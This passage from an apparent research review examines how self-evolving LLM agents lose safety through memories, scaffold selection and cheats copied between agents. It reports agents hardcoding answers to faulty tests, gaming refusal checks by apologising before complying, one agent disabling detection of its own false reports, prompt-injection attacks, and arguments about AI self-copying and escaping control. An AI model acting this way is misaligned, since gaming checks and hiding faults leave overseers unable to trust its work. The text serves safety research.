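The tool result has no baseline, so it doesn't show that anything got worse. The same models might write equally careless code on the second task without a saved tool, and running that version would show whether they do. In a related test, agents almost never noticed malicious code hidden in popular open-source projects, a weakness the models had from the start. They refused at most 7.3% of the projects, but an instruction to check for danger raised one model's refusals from 7.3% to 69.0%.

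Shao and colleagues also tested whether memories of past success can mislead an agent. They wrote 40 histories in which some action had earned good feedback, then posed a new case where that action was wrong. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the histories. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the test doesn't measure how often an agent would form such memories on its own.

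In one simulation, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, it was handing out refunds to earn good ratings.

Shao and colleagues attribute both memory results to agents relying on past experience without questioning it. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which supports their explanation, but most of the loss in refusals remained.

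### Selection or accumulation

Price's equation also applies to safety if z stands for an agent's refusal rate instead of its score. Selection then lowers the average refusal rate only if the agents that reproduce more refuse less. Any other decline comes from changes that occur as agents copy and extend their text.

The SE-Agent experiment compares an agent that has strategies with one that has none, so it can't separate the effect of selecting strategies from the effect of accumulating them. A control would give one agent strategies from its highest-scoring attempts and another the same number from attempts chosen at random. If both agents refused equally rarely, accumulation would be enough to explain the drop in refusals.

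AFlow does select by score, but the winning workflow's structure may explain most of the damage. Suppose each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time, the three attempts are independent, and the combining step always prefers an answer to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only when all three attempts do, which happens with probability

0.363³ = 0.048, or 4.8%

The measured rate was 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because three attempts at the same request tend to agree, but it suggests that the same workflow written by hand would have produced a similar drop. Selection's role was to find and keep a step that improved programming scores and happened to reduce refusals. Animal breeders call it a correlated response when selecting for one trait changes another. Researchers could test for this by checking whether higher-scoring workflows refuse less across all the workflows AFlow tried, including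 the rejected ones.

The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* makes the stronger claim that "safety is costly, and evolution optimizes costs away". By its calculation, losing 1% of safety per generation would remove 40% after 50 generations. The arithmetic is right (0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605), but it assumes every generation loses the same share.

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Harmony Harness*, where they evolved scaffolds for writing secure code with Gemini 3.6 Flash. When they selected only for code that worked, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 percentage points on the two benchmarks used in the search, but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on unfamiliar kinds of task. Each benchmark had about 30 tasks per test, so these changes amount to one or two tasks. Selecting for capability did little to improve security here, but didn't clearly erode it.

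### Harmless memories that make agents less safe

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested the effect of accumulated memories with better controls. Their agents collected memories only from harmless tasks, such as navigating websites or doing household chores in a simulator, and retrieved the three most relevant memories for each new task. The researchers then gave the agents harmful tasks. As a control, they replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful web tasks that the agents carried out.

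| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

The longer input made little difference, so the content of the memories caused most of the increase. Retrieving more memories made GPT-4o even less safe. Most of the decline in safety came early, with some further decline in runs of more than 800 steps. The effect did not depend on memories outcompeting each other, so it is good evidence that accumulation alone can make an agent less safe.

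Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the memories' content, which is mostly instructions for completing tasks. A memory such as "open the cabinet, then place the object inside" pushes the agent to act and gives no example of refusing. Some memories, though, only corrected a formatting fault that had stopped the agent from finishing, so the earlier agent was less capable rather than more cautious. Such corrections accounted for 38.9% of the cases in which Claude 4.5 Sonnet turned from safe to unsafe on household tasks.

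When agents also encountered harmful tasks and stored their refusals, they later carried out fewer harmful requests but completed fewer ordinary tasks. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) studies agents that repeatedly receive an explicit reward for breaking a rule, and reports that initially well-behaved models soon abandon the rule.

### Old scores that keep unsafe programs in use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, isolated the effect of selection. They started with correct programs that checked a user's permission before every protected action, and asked models to make the programs cheaper to run. One way to do this is to store the result of the check and repeat it only when the version number of the user's access token changes. Programs that did this passed all the tests.

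The researchers then introduced permissions that depended on someone else's approval. That person could withdraw approval without changing the token's version number, so the programs that relied on the version number kept acting without permission. The original programs, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

After 100 iterations, 22 of 48 searches using selection code from OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine were still choosing an unsafe program. Each of those 22 searches had a correct program in its archive but didn't choose it because it ranked programs by scores from before the rules changed. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the same archives with up-to-date tests, all 48 yielded a correct program. On separately written tests, 6 of the 48 chosen programs still acted without permission, compared with 24 under the old scores.

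Both rankings used the same archives, so the difference came from the selection rule alone. This isolates the effect of selection much better than comparing agents before and after evolution. However, the result covers only one staged change, and all 22 failures came from programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Another common rule is to keep the current program if no new one passes the tests, even when the current program fails too. In 14 cases where the current program and both proposed replacements failed, this rule always left an unsafe program in use, while going back to the original program always restored safety.

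### Selecting scaffolds for safety

Selection can preserve a fault, but it can also remove one when candidates are selected partly for safety. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Under Fire*, evolved scaffolds to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A candidate could become a parent only if it was about as useful as the original scaffold. Among these, the search favoured candidates that no other candidate beat on every measure of safety and usefulness.

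The search used GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers then moved the best scaffold to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B without further changes.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, evolved | Qwen3.5, original | Qwen3.5, evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 282 of 560 | 17 of 560 | 180 of 560 | 5 of 560 |
| User's task completed under attack | 202 of 560 | 219 of 560 | 341 of 560 | 355 of 560 |
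| User's task completed with no attack | 27 of 60 | 28 of 60 | 41 of 60 | 39 of 60 |

The evolved scaffold blocked almost all the attacks with little loss of usefulness. On another measure of usefulness, GPT-4o-mini's successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 25. On a broader safety benchmark with a small Qwen model, a similar search lowered the rate of unsafe behaviour from 82.6% to 62.0%, but helpfulness also fell, from 54.8% to 48.3%.

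Yu and colleagues compared several ways of selecting for code that both works and is secure. The table shows the percentage of 30 search tasks on which the code worked, was secure, or both.

| What the search selected for | Works | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 |
| Working code only | 73.3 | 60.0 | 56.7 |
| Security only | 70.0 | 66.7 | 46.7 |
| Weighted average of the two | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
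| One objective, with a minimum for the other | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Harmony Harness | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

Selecting only for security did not increase the amount of code that was both secure and working, compared with no search. Requiring a fixed minimum level of security did little to improve it, probably because selection did not favor code that exceeded the minimum.

Harmony Harness instead judges a scaffold by its largest weighted shortfall:

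g = max over objectives j of λⱼ |zⱼ − fⱼ|

Here fⱼ is the scaffold's score on objective j, zⱼ is the best score any scaffold has reached on that objective, and λⱼ is the objective's weight. Lower values of g are better. Suppose the best scores for function and security are both 100 and the weights are equal. A scaffold that scores 90 for function and 60 for security has a higher average than one that scores 74 for both, but its largest shortfall is 40 points instead of 26, so the balanced scaffold ranks higher. The system keeps several scaffolds, each the best for a different set of weights.

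The rule accounts for only part of the system's lead. Harmony Harness also separates general components from those specific to one benchmark, and it assembles a workflow for each task. Without these two features, the same rule produced code that was both secure and working 63.3% of the time.

An earlier search by Rosser and Foerster also evolved scaffolds for safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) cites a 79.4% improvement in safety from this search but gives no figure for its effect on capability.

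### How selection can game a safety score

An agent can easily avoid unsafe actions by doing very little. Wang and colleagues tested an existing defence that filters the agent's tools. It cut successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 282 to 26, but the agent then completed only 3 of 60 ordinary tasks. A search that scored only resistance to attack would favour such a filter. Requiring a minimum level of usefulness would exclude it, but the search could still produce a scaffold that does well only on the test cases.

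In Yu and colleagues' experiments, a search modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which combined function and security into one score, raised security by 20 points on the tasks it used. That gain disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability, while Harmony Harness kept 20.0 points of its 36.6-point gain. The evolved scaffolds had partly learned to recognise particular flaws, and with only 30 tasks, some of the apparent gains were probably luck.

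Selection will also favour agents that exploit mistakes in how a test scores safety. Gringras found that a keyword check for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings from a model acting as judge. If a search used the keyword check, an agent could raise its safety score by apologising before doing what the user asked. Evolved code can also interfere with the evidence, as it did when the agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment disabled the detection of its own false reports.

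Wang and colleagues responded by making the test evolve as well. A second search wrote new attacks against scaffolds that had resisted the old ones, and kept only those that succeeded while the user's task was also completed. It found 82 such attacks, of which 43 worked against all four other scaffolds the researchers tried. The original scaffolds were therefore less secure than the fixed test had indicated. When the researchers continued the scaffold search with the new attacks included, it found many more very safe candidates than an equally long search without them. An evolving test is harder to memorise, but it still covers only the kinds of attack that its generator can produce.

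### Reading and undoing changes

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) argues that self-improvement is less dangerous when it changes only the scaffold, because people can observe every change, the potential for self-improvement seems limited, and developers can add safety tests that each new version must pass. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own code, with every change tracked in the version-control system Git so that it is visible and reversible.

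The misevolution results support part of this argument. SE-Agent's weights never changed, so removing its strategies restores the agent that refused 159 of 160 requests. A developer could also delete one bad lesson and keep the rest, as with E-SPL's evolved advice.

Harmful revisions can be hard to spot. AFlow's winning workflow looked harmless, and each memory in Zhao and colleagues' experiments was harmless by itself, so a reviewer who read every line could have approved them all. Evolved prompts that encourage cheating usually do so explicitly, but Biddulph and Carroll note that a prompt need not mention a fault that the model already shows without it. They also found that long prompts contain many instructions that don't affect the score. They had a model remove these while checking that performance held up, which leaves less for a person to review.

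To roll back safely, a system also has to retest an older version before restoring it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, some older programs that had once passed every test were unsafe under the new rules. If no version passes, the system has to stop. Safety also depended on which program was repaired. Across 42 failed programs, editing the failed version left 14 unsafe after six generations, while editing the original left one. Systems that tested fully, or rolled back only to versions that passed current tests, ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43%, not counting the cost of testing.

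Checks on updates can also reject good changes. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that agents adopted from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of improvements they missed from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that blocking a bad action at the last moment usually leaves in place the memory or workflow that led to it.

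An agent that can edit its scaffold may remove the restrictions written there. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) therefore recommends, as Weng does, keeping safeguards where the agent cannot change them. It also recommends that people review evolved code before use.

### What a test of the bare model covers

Most published safety scores come from sending questions straight to a model. Gringras tested how well such scores predict behaviour inside a scaffold, using six leading models, three hand-built scaffolds and about 60,000 graded answers. Two of the scaffolds lowered average safety by 0.8 points. The third lowered it by 7.3 points. That scaffold splits a question into parts, passes them to separate model calls and merges the answers.

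Some individual results changed much more than the average. On a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with them, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points worse with the third scaffold, and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points better. This is partly because the scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options when it split the question. Switching from multiple choice to open answers changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points even without a scaffold, so some of the change came from the measurement and not from the models' behaviour.

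In Gringras's data, the choice of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%, but the benchmarks were mostly question-and-answer tests. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenART Arena*, attacked 75 combinations of agent software and model during long tasks with tools. In their analysis, the agent software explained a further 7.6% of the variation in the attacks' success after accounting for the model and its ability to do the tasks.

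A test of the bare model shows how its weights respond to a plain request, and the result holds as long as the weights and test conditions stay the same. It can reveal dangerous knowledge or a weak tendency to refuse, which a developer should know before building around the model, but the finished agent can be safer or less safe than the bare model. With fixed weights, memories reduced one agent's refusals from nearly all harmful requests to about half, and an evolved scaffold reduced the share of attacks that succeeded against another agent from half to 3%. A developer who lets an agent revise itself therefore needs to test the whole system on tasks not used in the search, and to test it again whenever a new version goes into use or the rules it must follow change.

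## Cheating that spreads between agents, and the Darwinian argument about AI

People built AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine to copy programs in a loop. Agents that work together also copy from each other when they read shared files, notes and messages, and people pass prompts and agent templates around. Nobody designs this copying as a search, but selection can still occur because some behaviours get copied more than others. The best-known argument that this is dangerous is about AI systems as a whole, while the best experimental evidence comes from small teams of coding agents.

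### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that it may become a dominant force in AI development because competition between companies and between countries weakens deliberate safety measures. He concludes that the most influential AI agents of the future will probably be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they have selfish intentions. By this definition, an AI that takes over a person's job can count as selfish even if it has no concept of a person.

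The second premise rests on Lewontin's three conditions. AI agents will vary, because companies, armies and individuals want different things from them. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers adapt what already works. Agents will also differ in fitness, because people adopt some more than others. An agent can spread because it is useful, but also because it merely appears useful or is hard to switch off. If two systems are otherwise equal, a company is less likely to remove the one built more deeply into its daily work. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better, and competitors will then copy it.

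Animals sometimes cooperate, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people. Relatives help each other because they share genes, but AIs would share far more with each other than with people. Unrelated animals exchange favours, but a much more capable AI would have little to gain from trading with people.

This argument doesn't require a model's weights to evolve. Hendrycks says that heredity, which he calls retention, needs only some similarity between successive versions, and that agents could achieve it by imitating earlier agents' behaviour. A prompt that thousands of users copy and adapt meets this condition just as well as a retrained model. But most of his examples involve new generations of AI systems, which can differ in their trained dispositions as well as their prompts. With fixed weights, selection has fewer traits to act on, so the argument applies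 in a weaker form.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, turn the conditions for evolution into a checklist for auditors. Auditors would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, keep and vary what it inherits, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. Prompts, memories and tools count as heritable if they persist. Under the proposal, developers of high-impact agents would have to record the ancestry of each prompt and memory, and could not let agents deploy themselves unsupervised.

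### Domestication and going feral

The main published objection is that we can predict very little about what will evolve just from knowing that Lewontin's conditions are met. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, point out that dogs meet all three, yet breeders have made many of them meek and obedient. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, then draws a conclusion that holds only when selection is blind. They also note that engineers make large, deliberate changes and that companies borrow freely from one another. Both practices make AI development less like evolution in nature, where most changes are small and undirected and most organisms inherit only from their parents.

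Boudry and Friederich define domestication by who controls reproduction. A domesticated AI can still be dangerous if someone breeds it for aggression, as people do with fighting dogs. They also accept part of Hendrycks's argument, that selection would probably favour self-preservation and dominance if AI systems were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human control.

Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding, and argues that breeders under competitive pressure don't choose freely. A company that picks its most competitive agent over its safest one is selecting for what the market rewards, so he sees little value in distinguishing artificial from natural selection here. Boudry and Friederich answer that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and regulators and courts punish failures. The example shows that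 competition can favour safety when accidents are public and harm customers. It is less reassuring about faults that customers cannot see or that mainly harm other people.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish breeding from evolution in an open environment, and think that comparing AI to domesticated animals is falsely reassuring. Boudry quotes and responds to their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* One objection is that farmers select for traits such as fur colour or milk, which don't affect their control over the animal, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which does affect their control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. This reply is weak because a chess program can only make moves in a chess game.

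Another objection is that when anyone can download a model or copy an agent template, control over reproduction is spread among users, hobbyists and competitors. Boudry responds that these people are still breeders, even if there are thousands of them with different aims. He thinks this variety makes it less likely that all AI systems will evolve towards the same selfish type. That is plausible if the aims differ, but Hendrycks argues that competition gives everyone some of the same aims.

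In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that even careful breeding can fail, because breeders can test only how a complex system behaves and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but say it could let uncontrolled evolution begin.

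Both sides agree that blind evolution of AI would be dangerous. Boudry even accepts that imperfect attempts to remove feral AIs would favour those best at evading removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. The two sides disagree about how near such a situation is, which depends largely on whether people control what gets copied.

### How a cheat spreads through a team

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied copying among agents with fixed weights. The 17 preregistered experiments used six leading models and 20,111 agents, with each agent counted once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. Vaid instructed the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete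 the task. Agents that cheated typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. In a follow-up experiment, Vaid traced the increase to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of the agents who worked alone but were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

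Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because the teams that had produced one may have had problems on which cheating was easier. Experiments in which Vaid planted the record avoid this difficulty. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
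|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44 | 96 | 100 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 86 | 94 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17 | 58 | 68 |

The effect was large in all three models, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible. Vaid cites an experiment by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so resistance may depend on the model version or the setting.

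Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When a note said that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives agents both permission to cheat and a working method, and that rejection removes the permission but leaves the method visible.

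Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced this to 12 agents, and a second warning reduced it to 2. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the previous code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. No code carried an "accepted" label. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the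 rest.

Most of the 11% of agents who cheated in the first round can't have copied the planted agent, because its six neighbours made up only about 3% of the 191 agents whose behaviour was free to vary. Some may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, though they had seen no cheating.

The comparison between neighbours is also weaker evidence than the planted records, because nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random. If some problems are easier to cheat on, agents working on them will cheat more and so will their neighbours. The planted records show that seeing a cheat causes more cheating, and the networks show that cheating can grow in a large group even when nothing labels it as acceptable.

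### Which of Lewontin's conditions this meets

The agents varied even though they shared the same weights. They saw different records and their replies involved some randomness, so some cheated and others did not.

The evidence for heredity is mixed. Agents that saw a cheat often did the same, although in the first experiment each cheating agent wrote its own code, so they inherited the method rather than the text. Cheating carried over to a second problem mainly within the same conversation. Of the agents shown an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% also cheated on the next problem in that conversation, compared with 32% of those first shown an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule on a second problem.

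Differential fitness is harder to establish. Every agent worked in every round, and the network showed each agent's code to the same number of neighbours, so no agent had more offspring in the ordinary sense. If the cheat itself is treated as the thing that reproduces, it gained more copies when the record labelled it "accepted", so its fitness differed between the two labels. But its fitness can't be compared with that of honest solutions in this study, because most agents would have written honest code without seeing any.

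The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread between agents, with some of the elements of natural selection, but they don't show cumulative evolution, in which later cheats would spread better than earlier ones.

The reviewer experiment bears on the argument about domestication. The reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated. The reviewer chose the label but couldn't control what agents copied, so its control over reproduction was incomplete by Boudry and Friederich's definition. The researcher still decided how many agents ran and what they could read, so this was far from AI reproducing in the wild. Someone running such a system could also delete rejected code from the record. Vaid recommends testing whether this stops the spread, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

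### Selection and correction

The Price equation, which divides a change in a population's average into selection and transmission bias, can show when this kind of copying would lead to lasting spread. Here the average is the share of prompts that tell agents to cheat. Selection raises that share if those prompts are copied more than honest ones, and transmission bias changes it when prompts are altered during copying. If software duplicates a file exactly, only selection matters. But a language model usually rewrites what it passes on, for example by shortening a prompt, summarising a memory or applying a teammate's method to its own problem. Because its weights are the same in every generation, it tends to change each copy in much the same direction. A fixed model therefore affects the evolution around it mainly through transmission bias, though it also affects selection if it chooses what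 to copy.

Suppose 10% of prompts tell agents to cheat, and these get copied 1.5 times as often as honest ones. Before any correction, their share of the copies is 0.15/1.05, or 14.3%. Now suppose the model removes the instruction to cheat from some of the copies it makes:

| | Model corrects 40% of cheating copies | Model corrects 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Initial share | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Change from selection | +4.3 points | +4.3 points |
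| Change from transmission bias | −5.7 points | −1.4 points |
| New share | 8.6% | 12.9% |

Selection is equally strong in both cases, but the model's habits decide whether cheating declines or spreads. In general, if the share of cheating prompts is q, their copying advantage is s and the model corrects a fraction c, the next share is

q′ = s(1 − c)q / (1 + (s − 1)q)

When cheating is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so cheating spreads only if s(1 − c) is greater than 1. If cheating prompts were copied 1.5 times as often as honest ones (s = 1.5), they would spread only if the model corrected fewer than a third of the copies. If they were copied twice as often, they would spread unless the model corrected at least half.

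Weak correction can still limit how far cheating spreads. With 10% correction, the share of cheating prompts in this example rises to 70% and stops there. At that point most prompts cheat, so a cheating prompt has only a small advantage over the average, and correction cancels it.

The example assumes that the model never adds an instruction to cheat. If it added one to 1% of honest copies, cheating would settle at about 7% with 40% correction instead of disappearing. This is a realistic concern, since some of Vaid's agents cheated without having seen another agent do it.

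This also reveals a gap in the argument that AI evolution will favour selfish traits. In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version of Lewontin's conditions, which requires variation to be "retained without developmental bias". A shared model that tends to correct certain traits introduces such a bias. Natural selection can still occur, because the stricter conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, but higher fitness no longer guarantees that a trait will spread. To predict which traits will spread, one has to measure how copying changes them as well as which ones people and agents prefer.

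### Copying without selection

Transmission bias can be measured separately from selection by giving each text exactly one successor, so that no text is copied more than another. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, did this with 20 human-written texts and six language models. A model received a text, produced a new version and passed it to another instance of the same model, and so on for 50 steps. Depending on the experiment, the model was told to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it.

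Small changes can accumulate in such a chain. If each copy removed 10% of the remaining toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), 50 copies would leave only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, of it. In the experiments, toxicity quickly fell to near zero. Changes in other traits depended more on the model. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them.

Perez and colleagues describe these tendencies with "attractors", values towards which texts move from different starting points. For each trait, they fitted a straight line to the results:

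final value = a + b × initial value

If b lies between −1 and 1, repeating the chain moves the trait towards an attractor at a/(1 − b). The attractor's strength is 1 − |b|, so when b is near zero, the attractor is strong and the starting text hardly matters. For example, if a is 0.3 and b is 0.4, the attractor is at 0.5, and a text that starts at −0.5 reaches 0.1 after one chain of 50 steps and 0.34 after a second.

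The fitted lines implied an attractor for every combination of model, task and trait. Attractors were strongest for toxicity, and stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom. Rephrasing preserved more of the original than continuing a story did. If the same holds for agents, a cheat written as an exact command should survive copying better than one that each agent has to express in its own way.

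One copy's behavior can also be a poor guide to how a long chain of copies will behave, so a developer who tests only single replies could choose the wrong model. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B initially produced less toxic output than Llama 3 8B, but after nine generations Llama's output was much less toxic than Mistral's.

These results support the idea that a fixed model can steer what it copies, but they don't show that it will correct cheating. The models are old, and developers train models heavily against toxic language, which is easy to recognise, whereas a cheat can look like ordinary code. Vaid's experiment with written notes is more relevant, because it tested one step of transmission with a much newer model. Exposure to an accepted cheat increased later cheating by 38 percentage points within a conversation, but by only 7 through notes. Most of the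 effect disappeared in that one step, though the experiment doesn't show whether the notes rejected the cheat or just didn't mention it.

Repeated copying can also strengthen a bad tendency. *Searching for Structure* (2024) studies models that pass an invented language from one generation to the next. It starts from the principle that cultural evolution can turn weak biases into strong effects. If a model has a slight bias towards finishing a task over obeying a rule, a chain of agents could gradually weaken the rule even when nobody rewards cheating.

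### One model behind every agent

Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, but a developer can change all the agents at once by replacing the model.

Replacing the model could greatly reduce cheating. In the earlier example, suppose cheating has reached 70% under a model that corrects 10% of copies. If the developer replaces it with one that corrects 40%, the share falls to 47% after one generation and below 10% after nine. The change doesn't have to spread through the population first, as a gene would in animals. The difference between gpt-5.6-luna and Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments suggests that changing the model can have an even larger effect.

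But the developer has to notice the problem and have a better model ready. Replacing the model also leaves the old prompts, memories and records in place, so the new model will still read whatever the old one wrote. The developer may not control every copy either, because people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them. This gives some force to the objection about downloadable models that Boudry tries to answer. A replacement with a new fault would also spread that fault everywhere at once.

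This weakness resembles that of a field planted with a single variety of crop. Hendrycks notes that farmers avoid such planting because one disease could destroy everything, and that an agent's exact copies would all share its vulnerabilities. With gpt-5.6-luna, one accepted cheat was enough to make 96% of agents cheat. A hundred more agents with the same model and the same record would have added very little protection.

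Agents that share weights can still behave differently in different roles. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed and recognised nearly all the cheats, while about a third of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Honest agents running on the same model could also write warnings that stopped others from cheating. A different prompt can therefore bring out a safeguard the model already has, but a cheat that the model cannot recognise would get past every reviewer that runs on that model.

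Using several models would reduce this risk. Suppose one model corrects 10% of cheating copies, another corrects all of them, and copies are assigned to the two models at random. A rare cheat with a copying advantage of 1.5 would die out if the second model made just over a quarter of the copies, since 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.74 is slightly less than 1. Vaid's networks each used a single model, so they didn't test this. Using several models wouldn't help if the stricter model served a separate group of agents that the cheat never reached.

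Whether the shared model helps or harms depends largely on how quickly someone acts. Each of Vaid's agents could make at most 20 tool calls before submitting its work, and cheating nearly tripled in three rounds. Developers are unlikely to find, test and install a new model that quickly. In the short term, the people running a group of agents have to rely on faster measures, such as hidden tests, early warnings and removing cheats from the shared record. Replacing the model better suits faults that persist after those measures have slowed the spread.
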